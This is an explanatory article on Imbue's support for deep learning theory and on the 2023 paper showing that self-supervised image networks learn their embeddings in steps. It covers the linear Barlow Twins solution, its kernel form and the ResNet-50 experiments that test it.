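# Deep learning theory at Generally Intelligent (now Imbue) and the stepwise self-supervised learning paper

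## The company, its reasons for supporting theory, and the method it studied

Imbue, a San Francisco company called Generally Intelligent until 2023, builds tools for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It has also supported basic research into how neural networks learn. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs. Engineers wrote the rules of this procedure but mostly cannot predict what it will produce. Deep learning theory is the attempt to predict this with mathematics and controlled experiments.

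The company's best-known contribution to that effort is a 2023 paper by Simon, Knutins and colleagues. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* argues that networks trained on images without labels learn their representation of the data one dimension at a time.

### From recruiting software to open agents

The company grew out of Sourceress, a startup that used machine learning to match job candidates with employers. In an early interview, Imbue's *A new AI research lab*, co-founder and chief technology officer Josh Albrecht said that the recruiting product worked but would not grow as large as the founders wanted, and that they had been considering a move into AI research since their seed funding. Imbue's *We build tools that put software under your control* dates the founding to 2021, although the team was already publishing experiments in August 2020.

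The company launched publicly in October 2022 with a statement titled *Introducing Generally Intelligent*, in which it gave its goal as generally capable agents with human-like intelligence and described itself as primarily a research organization. Its backers had contributed over $20 million and committed more than $100 million in future funding through a mix of options and technical milestones. They included Jed McCaleb, founder of the Astera Institute, and Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on the language model GPT-3. The backers had also agreed to set no commercial milestones in the medium term, which partly explains how the company could fund theory.

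In 2023 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of over $1 billion and renamed itself Imbue. It said in the funding announcement that it was already training its own language models, with more than 100 billion parameters, and testing them in coding agents for its own staff. Imbue later became concerned that companies with central control of agents might steer users towards whatever earns money, and it decided to help people make and control their own. In published remarks to staff at the start of 2026, Albrecht said the company would support many small open projects instead of one main product. Kanjun Qiu, the chief executive, described the business in an April 2026 episode of Imbue's podcast as "open agent infrastructure tools".

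The company's list of products has kept changing. Its homepage, *Your tools should work for you, not the company that built them*, now leads with Studio, for reshaping one's personal computer; Bouncer, a filter for feeds on X; and Cloud in a Bottle, for hosting one's own software. AI Engineer's August 2026 profile, *Imbue*, also lists several tools for programmers, including Sculptor, a workspace for running coding agents in parallel.

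Catalyst, which the company open-sourced in July 2026, bears directly on theory. It keeps a population of rival ideas about a research problem, has language-model agents run experiments on them, and gives most effort to the ideas that score best. Imbue's *Automating AI model research with evolution* (2026) reports that Catalyst improved a small language model about three times as much as an ordinary coding agent did. Imbue's *Autonomous theory discovery* (2026) describes a harder test, in which Catalyst had to explain an oddity in the training of small networks. The neurons all point in one direction at first, then split off towards two directions in clusters instead of individually. Three language models, each running inside Catalyst, converged on the right mechanism within five rounds, but a weaker fourth did not. The clusters depend on how much data the network sees at each training step.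 The company still strongly advises against submitting Catalyst's output for publication.

### Why an agent company pays for theory

At its launch, Imbue wrote that research into the foundations of deep learning allowed it to create agents more effectively. It also argued that it is difficult to build a safe bridge or chemical process without working out the underlying theory, and that the same should be true of capable AI. In its 2023 announcement, Imbue made a stronger claim, writing that a theory of deep learning "must be developed" if models are to support robust agents and remain safe in the long run.

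By late 2025, Imbue had added a political reason to these two. In *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents*, Boulos (2025) listed research that makes neural networks understandable as one of the conditions that sustain open agents, which let individuals control the technology they use. In the April 2026 podcast, Qiu said the company funds the work because a scientific theory of deep learning is a great tool for "democratization of power". According to the text Imbue published with the episode, if engineers could design these systems deterministically, more people could build them in the open and a few firms would find them harder to monopolize. On the podcast, Albrecht also returned to the bridge analogy, saying that someone who treats a bridge as a black box can say only that it hasn't fallen down yet.

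The political argument has a gap that the safety argument does not. Theory would spread power only if it helped poorer developers more than rich ones, and neither Qiu nor Albrecht argued that it would. Published theory is free to everyone, but the example of useful theory that came up in the podcast, a method for tuning a small model and carrying the settings over to a large one, is most useful to people who train large models. Theory may well help poorer developers more overall, since they can afford less trial and error.

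At the time of the 2023 paper, James (Jamie) Simon was a fourth-year doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Mike DeWeese, and a research fellow at the company, according to Imbue's *Jamie Simon, UC Berkeley*. He also held a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Three of his five co-authors, Maksis Knutins, Abraham Fetterman and Albrecht, worked at the company. The other two were Daniel Geisz, at Berkeley, and Liu Ziyin, at the University of Tokyo. Simon has since finished his doctorate, in physics, and was still a research fellow at Imbue in April 2026.

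### Self-supervised learning, collapse and the BYOL dispute

In supervised learning, people label the data and the network learns to reproduce the labels. Self-supervised learning (SSL) replaces the labels with a task made from the data itself, such as predicting one half of an image from the other. Language models learn from text this way. In the early interview, Albrecht called SSL the most promising area of research because it finds patterns in the natural world without human supervision.

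The 2023 paper studies a family of SSL techniques called joint-embedding methods. For example, an algorithm might take two random crops of a photograph of a dog. The two crops form a positive pair, meaning two views of one input. The network turns each crop into an embedding, a list of *d* numbers, and training pushes the two embeddings closer together. Researchers usually evaluate the network by freezing it, fitting a linear classifier to its embeddings using some labels, and reporting the classifier's accuracy.

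The network can do well at the training task by giving every image the same embedding, which makes all pairs match perfectly but leaves the embeddings worthless. This failure is called collapse. It can also be partial, with embeddings that vary but in too few dimensions. Contrastive methods guard against collapse by adding negative examples, which are views of different images, and using a loss that pushes their embeddings apart.

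In 2020 Grill, Strub and colleagues at DeepMind published *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL), a method that uses no negative examples. It trains one network to predict the output of a second network on another view of the same image, while the second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. The loss does not rule out collapse, but BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test with 1,000 classes, and it was not clear why.

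Fetterman and Albrecht found a possible answer by accident. They reproduced BYOL using code they had written for another method, and their network learned nothing because it lacked batch normalization. This step rescales each value inside a network by its average and spread over the current batch, the group of images processed together. They tested variants on STL-10, a small image dataset with ten classes, and published the results in Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020). The variants differ in the two small networks, called projection and prediction, that BYOL places on top of the main image network.

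| Variant, after ten passes through the data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BYOL, batch normalization in projection and prediction | 57.7 |
| BYOL, batch normalization in projection only | 55.3 |
| BYOL, batch normalization in prediction only | 48.0 |
| BYOL, layer normalization in both | 29.4 |
| BYOL, no normalization in either | 28.3 |
| Contrastive loss, no normalization in either | 44.1 |
| Random baseline | 28.8 |

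Layer normalization also rescales values, but within a single image, so no information passes between images. Since it did not help, Fetterman and Albrecht concluded that batch normalization helped because it used the other images in the batch. Batch normalization subtracts what the batch has in common, which prevents the outputs from all being the same. They argued that BYOL was therefore contrastive in effect, with each image compared against the average of its batch. The embeddings were consistent with this argument. Without normalization in the two small networks, the cosine similarity between views (1 means the same direction) was 0.9999 whether or not they came from the same image. With batch normalization, it was 0.88 for views of the same image and 0.27 for views of different ones.

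However, they also reported that the BYOL team had pointed out that their setup differed from the original. They then tried changing the optimizer to LARS, which adapts the step size layer by layer, or adding weight decay, which keeps weights small. With either change, a network with no batch normalization anywhere learned something, but much less, and only with careful tuning.

Richemond, Grill and colleagues at DeepMind replied in October 2020 with *BYOL works even without batch statistics*. They first confirmed the basic observation on ImageNet, where removing all batch normalization reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Batch normalization both compares images across a batch and gives each layer a sensible scale at the start of training. To keep only the second effect, they ran one batch through the network before training, recorded the averages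 and spreads, and used them to set each layer's initial scale and offset. After that, no image affected how another was processed, and accuracy reached 65.7%. They also tried replacing batch normalization with group normalization, which works within one image, and weight standardization, which rescales the weights. That version scored 73.9%, against 74.3% for the original.

So the measurement in the 2020 post held up and the explanation did not, at least as an account of what BYOL requires. Batch normalization may still have a contrastive effect where it is present; Richemond and colleagues showed that BYOL can do almost as well without one. They suspected that the choice of optimizer explained some of the disagreement between the two sets of experiments. (The post had itself recommended group normalization with weight standardization to practitioners wary of batch normalization, which is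 the very combination that undid its argument.)

The jump from 0.1% to 65.7% is the result in this exchange that matters most for the later theory. Both runs used the same loss, which collapse would have minimized, and they differed mainly in the network's initial scale. Knowing which solutions minimize a loss is therefore not enough to predict which one a network will find. That requires following the training from its starting point.

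### How Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg prevent collapse

The three methods in the 2023 experiments all have explicit protection against collapse, each of a different kind. SimCLR is contrastive. For an embedding *z* with partner *z′*, its loss is

−s(*z*, *z′*)/τ + log Σₖ exp(s(*z*, *z*ₖ)/τ),

where s is cosine similarity, the *z*ₖ are the embeddings of views in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss discriminates. The first term rewards agreement within the pair, and the second penalizes similarity to everything else. If all embeddings coincide, the first term is as low as it can go, but the second is as high as it can go.

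Barlow Twins, which Zbontar and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares dimensions instead of images. From a set of positive pairs it computes the cross-correlation matrix *C*, a *d*-by-*d* table in which the entry *C*ᵢⱼ records how strongly dimension *i* of one view's embedding correlates with dimension *j* of the other's. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ²,

with λ as an adjustable weight. The first sum vanishes when every dimension agrees across the two views, and the second when no dimension repeats another. Together they push *C* towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose *d* is 2. A network that always outputs zeros makes *C* all zeros, for a loss of 2. One that puts the same signal into both dimensions makes *C* all ones, for a loss of 2λ. To reach zero the network needs two separate signals.

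The network with a duplicated signal is a small example of partial collapse. The embeddings of many images can be treated as a cloud of points. The eigenvectors of the cloud's covariance matrix are a set of perpendicular axes, and the eigenvalue of each axis measures how far the points spread along it. When both coordinates are always equal, the cloud lies on a diagonal line, and its covariance matrix, the two-by-two matrix of ones, has an eigenvalue of 2 along that line and 0 across it. Rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which here is one. The rank is zero if the cloud shrinks to a point at the origin, and *d* if the embeddings use all *d* of their dimensions.

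VICReg, by Bardes and colleagues, also from 2021, uses three separate loss terms. The first pulls the embeddings of a positive pair together. The second penalizes any dimension whose standard deviation across the batch drops below a threshold, which prevents total collapse. The third pushes the covariance between different dimensions towards zero, so that they do not duplicate each other.

### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

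A kernel is a function *K*(*x*, *x′*) that measures the similarity of two inputs. Every model that is linear in its parameters has one. Such a model has the form *f*(*x*) = *w*·φ(*x*), where the features φ(*x*) are fixed and training adjusts only the weights *w*, and its kernel is φ(*x*)·φ(*x′*). When a training step corrects the model's output at *x*, the output at *x′* shifts in proportion to *K*(*x*, *x′*), so the kernel determines which patterns the model learns easily. More exactly, these patterns are the eigenvectors of the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and the model learns those with large eigenvalues fastest. This preference is called spectral bias, and Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the company's summary of the paper, presents stepwise learning as an instance of it.

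Real networks are nonlinear in their weights, but very wide ones are close to linear. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, under a suitable scaling, each weight in a wider network has to move less to fit the data, and at infinite width the output depends linearly on the weights throughout training. The kernel of that linear model is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, taken at two inputs. Simon conceded in Imbue's 2023 interview that an infinitely wide network sounds "insane" as an object of study, but studying it has been useful. For example, convolutional networks do better on images than fully connected ones, which Simon attributed to their kernels aligning better with image data. In this limit, however, hidden layers do not adapt to the data as they do in practice. Theorists can partly get around this by measuring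 the kernel on an actual finite network, the "empirical" NTK. Simon noted that a trained network looks a lot as if it had always had its final kernel.

By 2023 theorists had used the NTK to explain a good deal about supervised learning, and Simon and colleagues wanted to do the same for SSL. They started from a finding by Bardes and colleagues that SimCLR, Barlow Twins, VICReg, BYOL and SwAV all scored within a few percent of one another on ImageNet, despite differences in how they train. SimCLR pushes images apart, Barlow Twins and VICReg stop dimensions from repeating each other, and BYOL has no term against collapse. The close scores suggested that the methods might learn in a similar way, but did not prove it, because training similar networks on similar crops of the same photographs might be enough to produce them. Most earlier theorists had looked for a common cause in the algebra of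 the loss functions, whereas Simon and colleagues looked for one in the course of training.

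## The linear model and its exact solution

Simon and colleagues replaced the network with a much simpler model, *f*(*x*) = *Wx*, so that they could follow training from its starting point. The input *x* is a list of *m* numbers, such as the pixel values of a crop, and *W* is a *d*-by-*m* matrix of weights that turns *x* into an embedding of *d* numbers. This model would be bad at recognizing dogs, but its training can be solved exactly.

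The loss is a version of Barlow Twins with three simplifications. First, the weight λ is 1, so errors on and off the diagonal count equally and the loss is ‖*C* − *I*‖², the sum of the squared entries of *C* − *I*. Second, the matrix *C* is averaged with its transpose to make it symmetric, which has little effect because the order of the two crops is arbitrary. Third, there is no batch normalization.

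Removing batch normalization makes *C* depend on the scale of the weights. Batch normalization rescales the embeddings, so doubling every weight in a linear model would otherwise leave *C* unchanged. Without it, *C* shrinks along with the weights, so a model with tiny weights starts out almost collapsed. The stepwise result describes how the embeddings grow from that state.

With these changes, *C* = *W*Γ*W*ᵀ, where Γ is the feature cross-correlation matrix. It is the same kind of matrix as *C*, but computed on the inputs before the model acts on them:

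Γ = (1/2*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ*x*ᵢ′ᵀ + *x*ᵢ′*x*ᵢᵀ),

for *n* positive pairs (*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′). The data affect training only through Γ. Each eigenvector of Γ is a pattern of pixels, and its eigenvalue γ measures how strongly the pattern's presence in one view predicts its presence in the other. Overall brightness should have a large eigenvalue, since two crops of a photograph tend to be about equally bright. The exact value of one pixel relative to its neighbours should have a small one. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called a mode.

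### How the model learns a mode

The analysis uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow the weights change at the rate

d*W*/d*t* = 4(*I* − *W*Γ*W*ᵀ)*W*Γ.

In general this is a tangle, because the change in each weight depends on the others. It comes apart if training begins from an aligned start, in which each embedding dimension (after a suitable rotation) responds to exactly one of the top *d* modes. The strength of the response is a singular value of *W*, written *s*. The alignment then lasts throughout training, and each *s* follows its own equation:

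*s*′ = 4(1 − γ*s*²)γ*s*.

The quantity γ*s*² is the mode's entry on the diagonal of *C*, which the loss pushes towards 1. While *s* is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and *s* grows exponentially at rate 4γ. This is fast in relative terms, but a thousandth that has doubled is still only two thousandths, so for a long time the loss barely moves. Then γ*s*² becomes appreciable, the loss drops, the bracket shrinks to zero, and growth stops. The full solution is

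*s*(*t*) = exp(4γ*t*) / √(*s*(0)⁻² + γ(exp(8γ*t*) − 1)),

an S-shaped curve that levels off at γ^(−1/2). The mode is half learned, in the sense that γ*s*² = ½, at about the time

τ = −log(*s*(0)²γ) / (8γ).

The table uses an example with a three-dimensional embedding and modes with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.25. It gives the step times for two starting values and the time each mode takes to go from 10% to 90% learned.

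| Eigenvalue γ | Final *s* | Step time τ, *s*(0) = 0.001 | Step time τ, *s*(0) = 0.000001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.63 | 7.08 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 7.60 | 14.51 | 2.20 |

Each mode contributes a term (1 − γ*s*²)² to the loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the model learns that mode. So the loss starts at 3 and falls to 2 at around *t* = 1.73, to 1 at around 3.63, and to 0 at around 7.60. Starting a thousand times smaller makes the staircase clearer, because it roughly doubles the waits without changing the duration of the drops, which depends only on γ (last column).

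Steps can still blur together when modes have similar eigenvalues. Another mode with an eigenvalue of 0.24 would be half learned at *t* = 7.94, only 0.34 after the mode at 0.25. Since each drop takes more than 2 units of time, the two would look like one larger step. A smaller *s*(0) would separate them, but the gap would not match the length of a drop until *s*(0) was about 10⁻²². Real data have many modes with similar eigenvalues, so even this model predicts clear early steps followed by a smooth decline.

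### Starting from random weights

Training from an aligned start would require knowing the eigenvectors of Γ in advance, so nobody does it. The solution is interesting because of the claim that small random weights lead to nearly the same trajectory.

When *W* is close to zero, the term *W*Γ*W*ᵀ is negligible and the part of *W* along each mode grows at rate 4γ, independently of the rest. The top mode grows fastest, so by the time *W* is large enough to affect the loss, it consists almost entirely of that mode. This mode occupies one direction in the embedding space, and growth along that direction stops once the error *I* − *C* vanishes there. The second mode, now the largest in the remaining *d* − 1 directions, then fills one of them in the same way. After *d* modes there is no error left to drive growth, so mode *d* + 1 stays small however long training continues.

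With a one-dimensional embedding this argument is exact. All the components of *W* share the same bracket, so when the top component has grown by a factor *G*, a component with eigenvalue γ has grown by *G* to the power γ/γ₁, where γ₁ is the top eigenvalue. The smaller the initial components, the closer the result is to the pure top mode. Suppose two modes have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and both components start at 0.001. When the first has grown a thousandfold, to about 1, the second has grown only about 32-fold, to 0.03. If both start at 0.000001 instead, the second reaches only 0.001 by the time the first reaches about 1.

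With more dimensions, the competition is harder to analyze, and Simon and colleagues derived the result informally without proving it. Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks*, listed a proof as an open problem. They proved a weaker result, that the loss falls to zero exponentially if all the eigenvalues of *C* start strictly between 0 and 1. This rules out getting stuck, but it doesn't determine which of the many zero-loss solutions the model reaches. The guaranteed speed is also proportional to the smallest starting eigenvalue of *C*, so it is slowest for the tiny initializations that produce steps.

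*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that a closely related model, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, follows the same pattern as in the table above. From almost any random start of size ρ, training stays near each plateau for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on ρ. This makes the informal argument considerably more believable, although the proof does not cover the Barlow Twins loss.

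The other support is a numerical experiment in which Simon and colleagues trained the linear model on 500 positive pairs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Each view was a 20×20 crop, the embedding had ten dimensions, and the initial weights had a scale of 10⁻⁷. The loss fell in steps at close to the predicted times, and the eigenvalues of the embeddings rose one by one along the predicted curves.

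### The cheapest solution

Many different matrices *W* bring the loss to zero. They can use any *d* modes with positive eigenvalues, each scaled by γ^(−1/2), or various mixtures of modes. Training from small initial weights leads to the top *d* modes, which give the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. A mode with eigenvalue γ needs a squared weight of 1/γ to bring its correlation up to 1, so modes that the two views share strongly need less weight. In the example, the squared weights for the three modes add up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Replacing the third with a mode of eigenvalue 0.1 would also give zero loss, but would raise the sum to 13.

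The preference for small weights comes from the starting point and the way the weights grow, not from the loss. Researchers call this implicit bias. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) restates the result as a theorem with "some conditions on initialization" and adds that no choice of *W* can reach zero loss if Γ has fewer than *d* positive eigenvalues. Γ can have negative eigenvalues because it compares two different views, and a pattern may tend to change sign between them. The model cannot use such a pattern, and the pattern's weight shrinks under the equation above.

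Rotating every embedding in the same way leaves the loss unchanged, so the solution is determined only up to a rotation. The choice of rotation makes no difference to a linear classifier fitted afterwards.

### Why supervised learning has no plateaus

By contrast, a linear model trained on labels usually minimizes the squared distance between its output and the label, which is quadratic in the weights. For a single mode with target value *s*\*, the equation has the form *s*′ = 2γ(*s*\* − *s*). During training, the right-hand side is largest at *s* = 0, so learning starts immediately and slows as *s* approaches the target. Modes with larger eigenvalues still learn faster, but all modes start together and the loss declines smoothly. Very wide networks are nearly linear, so they behave the same way when trained on labels with this loss.

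The Barlow Twins loss is quartic in the weights *W*, because it is quadratic in *C* and *C* is quadratic in *W*. For one mode, the loss is (1 − γ*s*²)², which has two minima, at *s* = ±γ^(−1/2), and a local maximum at *s* = 0. The gradient is zero at that maximum, so a model that starts exactly there never moves, and one that starts close to it takes a long time to leave.

Physicists would recognize this as symmetry breaking, as when a pencil balanced on its point has to fall in some direction although no direction is special. Flipping the sign of every embedding has no effect on how well the two views agree, so the data cannot tell the model whether a bright image should get a positive or a negative value. The tiny random weights at the start settle the matter, and growth amplifies their choice. Labels remove the ambiguity by specifying the output, sign included, which is why the supervised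 model has somewhere to go from the first step. (When λ is not 1, the loss loses its full rotational symmetry but can still not distinguish a dimension from its negative.)

### From pixels to kernels

So far, the model can only combine raw pixel values. Replacing *x* with a list of features φ(*x*), which may be infinitely long, makes the model more expressive. The derivation stays the same, but Γ becomes too large to write down. Expressing everything through the kernel of these features avoids this problem.

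With *n* positive pairs there are 2*n* views, and the calculation starts from the 2*n*-by-2*n* matrix *K* of kernel values between them. A second matrix of the same size, *Z*, contains the information about which views belong together. Its entry for views *a* and *b* is

*Z*(*a*, *b*) = (1/2*n*) Σᵢ [*K*(*a*, *x*ᵢ)*K*(*x*ᵢ′, *b*) + *K*(*a*, *x*ᵢ′)*K*(*x*ᵢ, *b*)],

which is large when *a* resembles one half of some pair and *b* resembles the other half. The matrix *K*^(−1/2)*ZK*^(−1/2) then has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Γ. If *v*ⱼ is its *j*th eigenvector and *k*(*x*) lists the kernel values between a new input *x* and all the training views, then the *j*th dimension of the learned embedding is, up to rotation,

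γⱼ^(−1/2) *v*ⱼᵀ*K*^(−1/2)*k*(*x*).

So one can compute what the model would learn without training it, given the kernel and the pairs.

This procedure is a variant of kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions in feature space along which the data vary most. If the two views in every pair were identical, Γ would be the matrix of second moments of the features, and the model would find the same directions as uncentred kernel PCA, rescaled to equal size. When the views differ, the model finds variation that they share.

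An example from Esser and colleagues helps show why the distinction matters in practice. Points in a plane belong to two classes, centred one unit to the left and right of the origin, with a variance of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically within each class. Ordinary PCA with one dimension picks the vertical direction, because the overall variance there is 3, versus 2 horizontally, and so it doesn't separate the classes. Suppose instead that the model is trained on positive pairs, each consisting of two independent draws from the same class. The vertical coordinates of a pair are unrelated, so the vertical eigenvalue of Γ is 0, while the horizontal one is 1. The model therefore picks the horizontal direction, which separates the classes. Pairs like these more or less have the labels built in, whereas real crops give a rougher indication of the class. The theory takes the crops as given and doesn't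 explain which ones to use.

The model needs only a small change to handle image-caption pairs, such as those used to train CLIP-like models. Separate weight matrices turn the image features and text features into embeddings, and Γ becomes a rectangular matrix of correlations between the two kinds of feature. Its singular vectors replace the eigenvectors, so each mode consists of a visual pattern and a textual pattern that tend to occur together. From a balanced, aligned start, the equation for *s* is the same except for a factor of 2 instead of 4, and learning still happens in steps.

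### Does the kernel result apply to wide networks?

If a very wide network is linear in its weights, its neural tangent kernel can be used directly in these formulas. The claim that self-supervised learning amounts to kernel PCA in the infinite-width limit rests on this. However, the classic neural tangent kernel results were mostly proved for squared error on labels, and Simon and colleagues assumed that the kernel would also stay fixed under their loss.

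Fleissner and colleagues later proved this for networks with one hidden layer. They showed that the kernel's change during training shrinks like one over the square root of the width. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the kernel hardly changed once the layer had about a thousand neurons. But the theorem assumes that the initial loss is below 1, which means that every eigenvalue of *C* is already above zero and every embedding dimension is partly learned. The staircase starts with a loss of about *d*, before any dimension is learned, so the proof covers only what happens after the last plateau. Fleissner and colleagues thought the assumption was probably unnecessary, and their experiments did not impose it.

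The assumption fails for some other losses. Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels*, found that with contrastive losses based on the plain dot product, the kernel of a wide network can change drastically within a time proportional to the logarithm of the width. With losses based on cosine similarity, as in SimCLR, the kernel stays nearly constant for a number of steps that grows with the width. Whether kernel PCA is a reasonable model of a joint-embedding method in this limit therefore depends on the loss.

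### What was new

The S-shaped curve and the staircase were already known. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights without nonlinearities, trained on labels. They also assumed an aligned start and checked by simulation that small random starts give similar curves. They found the same logistic equation for each mode and showed that a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength.

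The plateaus in Saxe and colleagues' networks come from depth. The output depends on a product of weights from different layers, and when both are near zero, each grows slowly until the other is larger. Simon and colleagues' model has only one layer, and the product comes from the loss, which multiplies one embedding by another. Plateaus can therefore appear in self-supervised learning even in the limit where a network is linear in its weights and supervised training shows none. In the network that Saxe and colleagues solved, each mode ends at its own strength, so strong modes produce larger drops in the loss, whereas in the Barlow Twins model every learned mode ends with a correlation of 1 and lowers the loss by the same amount.

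The endpoint also had close precedents. In 2021, HaoChen and colleagues analysed a contrastive loss using a graph whose nodes are all possible augmented views, with edges between views of the same input. They showed that the best embeddings come from the graph's top eigenvectors. Other theorists reached similar conclusions for other losses before and around the time of the 2023 paper. But as Anil and colleagues pointed out, showing that a loss has the same optimum as PCA does not show that a network trained by gradient descent will perform PCA. Simon and colleagues added a description of which modes the model learns, in what order and when, and explained why it stops at one particular zero-loss solution out of infinitely many.

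*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) counts their work among the formal results on "saddle-to-saddle" learning, in which training passes close to a series of points where the loss is flat but can still fall in some direction. It also notes that nobody has proved that deeper networks behave this way throughout training. For the networks that people train on images in practice, the evidence has to come from experiments.

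## Tests on real image networks

Simon and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, each closer to ordinary practice than the last. In all of them they tracked the eigenvalues of the embeddings during training, to see whether these rose one after another as in the linear model. (For Barlow Twins they used the eigenvalues of *C*, and for SimCLR and VICReg those of the ordinary covariance matrix. Where they compared the two, the results were similar.)

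The first network had one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons and a ten-dimensional embedding. Simon and colleagues scaled its initial weights by 0.0001, then trained it with their simplified Barlow Twins loss for 7,000 epochs (passes through the data) on crops of 50 images. (The paper's appendix lists the images as CIFAR-10, but a figure caption lists them as STL-10.) A layer this wide should keep its neural tangent kernel roughly fixed, so the theory should apply, and the steps appeared as expected.

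### ResNet-50 from small initial weights

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with a small projection network on top to produce the embeddings. Simon and colleagues trained it on STL-10 with each of the three losses. They chose STL-10 over ImageNet and reduced the batch sizes and projection layers so that each model would train on a single GPU in under 24 hours. The embeddings had 512 dimensions for Barlow Twins and 128 for VICReg. Training lasted 320 epochs for Barlow Twins and SimCLR and 500 for VICReg.

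To make the steps in learning easier to see, the researchers multiplied all the initial weights by 0.093 for Barlow Twins, 0.087 for SimCLR and 0.133 for VICReg. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from 0.5 to 0.01 in SimCLR's case. To match the Barlow Twins loss to the theory, they set λ to 1 and removed batch normalization before the loss.

All three losses then fell in steps, with a new eigenvalue rising from zero at each one. Plots of the Barlow Twins embeddings showed a single point that stretched into a curve and then a surface. However, training was slower, and a linear classifier's accuracy was a few percent lower.

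This is good evidence that a deep, nonlinear network can learn in steps, even with SimCLR's loss, which looks quite different from the theory's. It is weaker evidence that networks usually learn this way, because Simon and colleagues tuned the initial scales until the steps were clear. The results also match the theory only in their stepwise pattern. Predictions based on the network's initial kernel matched the ResNet results poorly, and the paper's plots omit them, so the theory did not predict when any of these steps would happen.

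### Standard settings

With ordinary initial weights and learning rates, the eigenvalues are no longer uniformly small at the start. Simon and colleagues found that they separated into a lower band that had yet to grow and an upper band that had finished growing, with few in between. Eigenvalues moved from the lower band to the upper one during training. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, several seemed to move at a time, which Simon and colleagues considered a minor difference when an embedding has hundreds of dimensions.

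One would expect two bands if each direction grows quickly after a long wait, and the linear model's steps also blur together when eigenvalues are close. But the bands would look much the same if directions grew in groups for some other reason. The abstract's phrase "discrete, well-separated steps" fits the small-weight runs much better than the standard ones. SimCLR was a partial exception, because steps were visible even in its loss curve under standard settings. This surprised Simon and colleagues, who invited others to try to replicate it.

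### Hidden layers and BYOL

The theory covers only the final embeddings, but in practice people usually discard the last few layers after training and use a hidden layer's output as the representation. Simon and colleagues therefore repeated the small-weight measurements on hidden representations. They found steps there too, at the same times as in the embeddings, but had no explanation for this.

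However, a new step in the embeddings need not add a dimension to the main network's output, which is the layer people go on to use. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, tested several recent methods that protect the final embeddings against collapse, and found that the main network's output could still vary in only a few dimensions. In their toy example, the hidden representation is (*X*, 0), where *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final layers turn it into (*X*, |*X*|). The hidden representation has rank one, but the embedding has rank two because its two coordinates both vary and are uncorrelated.

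Simon and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they "did not immediately see stepwise learning" with BYOL, but gave no details. BYOL has no explicit term against collapse, so the symmetry-breaking argument from the linear model does not carry over directly. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) treats BYOL and its variants as forms of power iteration, a procedure that finds the top eigenvectors of a matrix by applying the matrix repeatedly. If that is right, BYOL may end up with similar modes to the other methods, though that would not establish whether it learns them in steps.

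### How well does the theory predict the embeddings?

Besides the order of learning, the theory's kernel solution gives a quantitative prediction of the final embeddings. To test it, Simon and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with 50-dimensional embeddings almost to convergence, starting from moderately small weights. They took 1,000 pairs of views, measured the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) between all 2,000 views, and put it into the formula for the embeddings.

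A linear classifier can use any weighted sum of the embedding dimensions, so what matters is the subspace that they span. Let the rows of *P* be *d* perpendicular unit vectors that span the actual subspace, and the rows of *P′* the same for the predicted one. The overlap is

*a*(*P*, *P′*) = (1/*d*) ‖*PP′*ᵀ‖²,

which is roughly the fraction of one subspace that lies within the other. Identical subspaces score 1. Random ones score *d*/2*n* on average, which here is 50/2,000, or 0.025. (The paper's text puts the maximum at *d* and the chance level at *d*²/2*n*, but that leaves out the factor of 1/*d*, which the figures in its tables include.)

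| Overlap with the actual embeddings | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prediction | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
| Top 50 eigenvectors of the NTK alone | 0.510 | 0.450 | 0.481 |
| Random subspaces | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The full prediction and the simpler one in the second row are both far above chance. The simpler one ignores which views belong together, yet it achieves 80% to 86% of the full prediction's advantage over chance. The part of the theory specific to self-supervised learning adds only 0.07 to 0.11. This small gain is partly to be expected, because the two predictions coincide when the views in each pair are identical, and crops of one photograph are often similar. Still, the experiment supports the choice of kernel much more than it supports the account of what SSL does with it.

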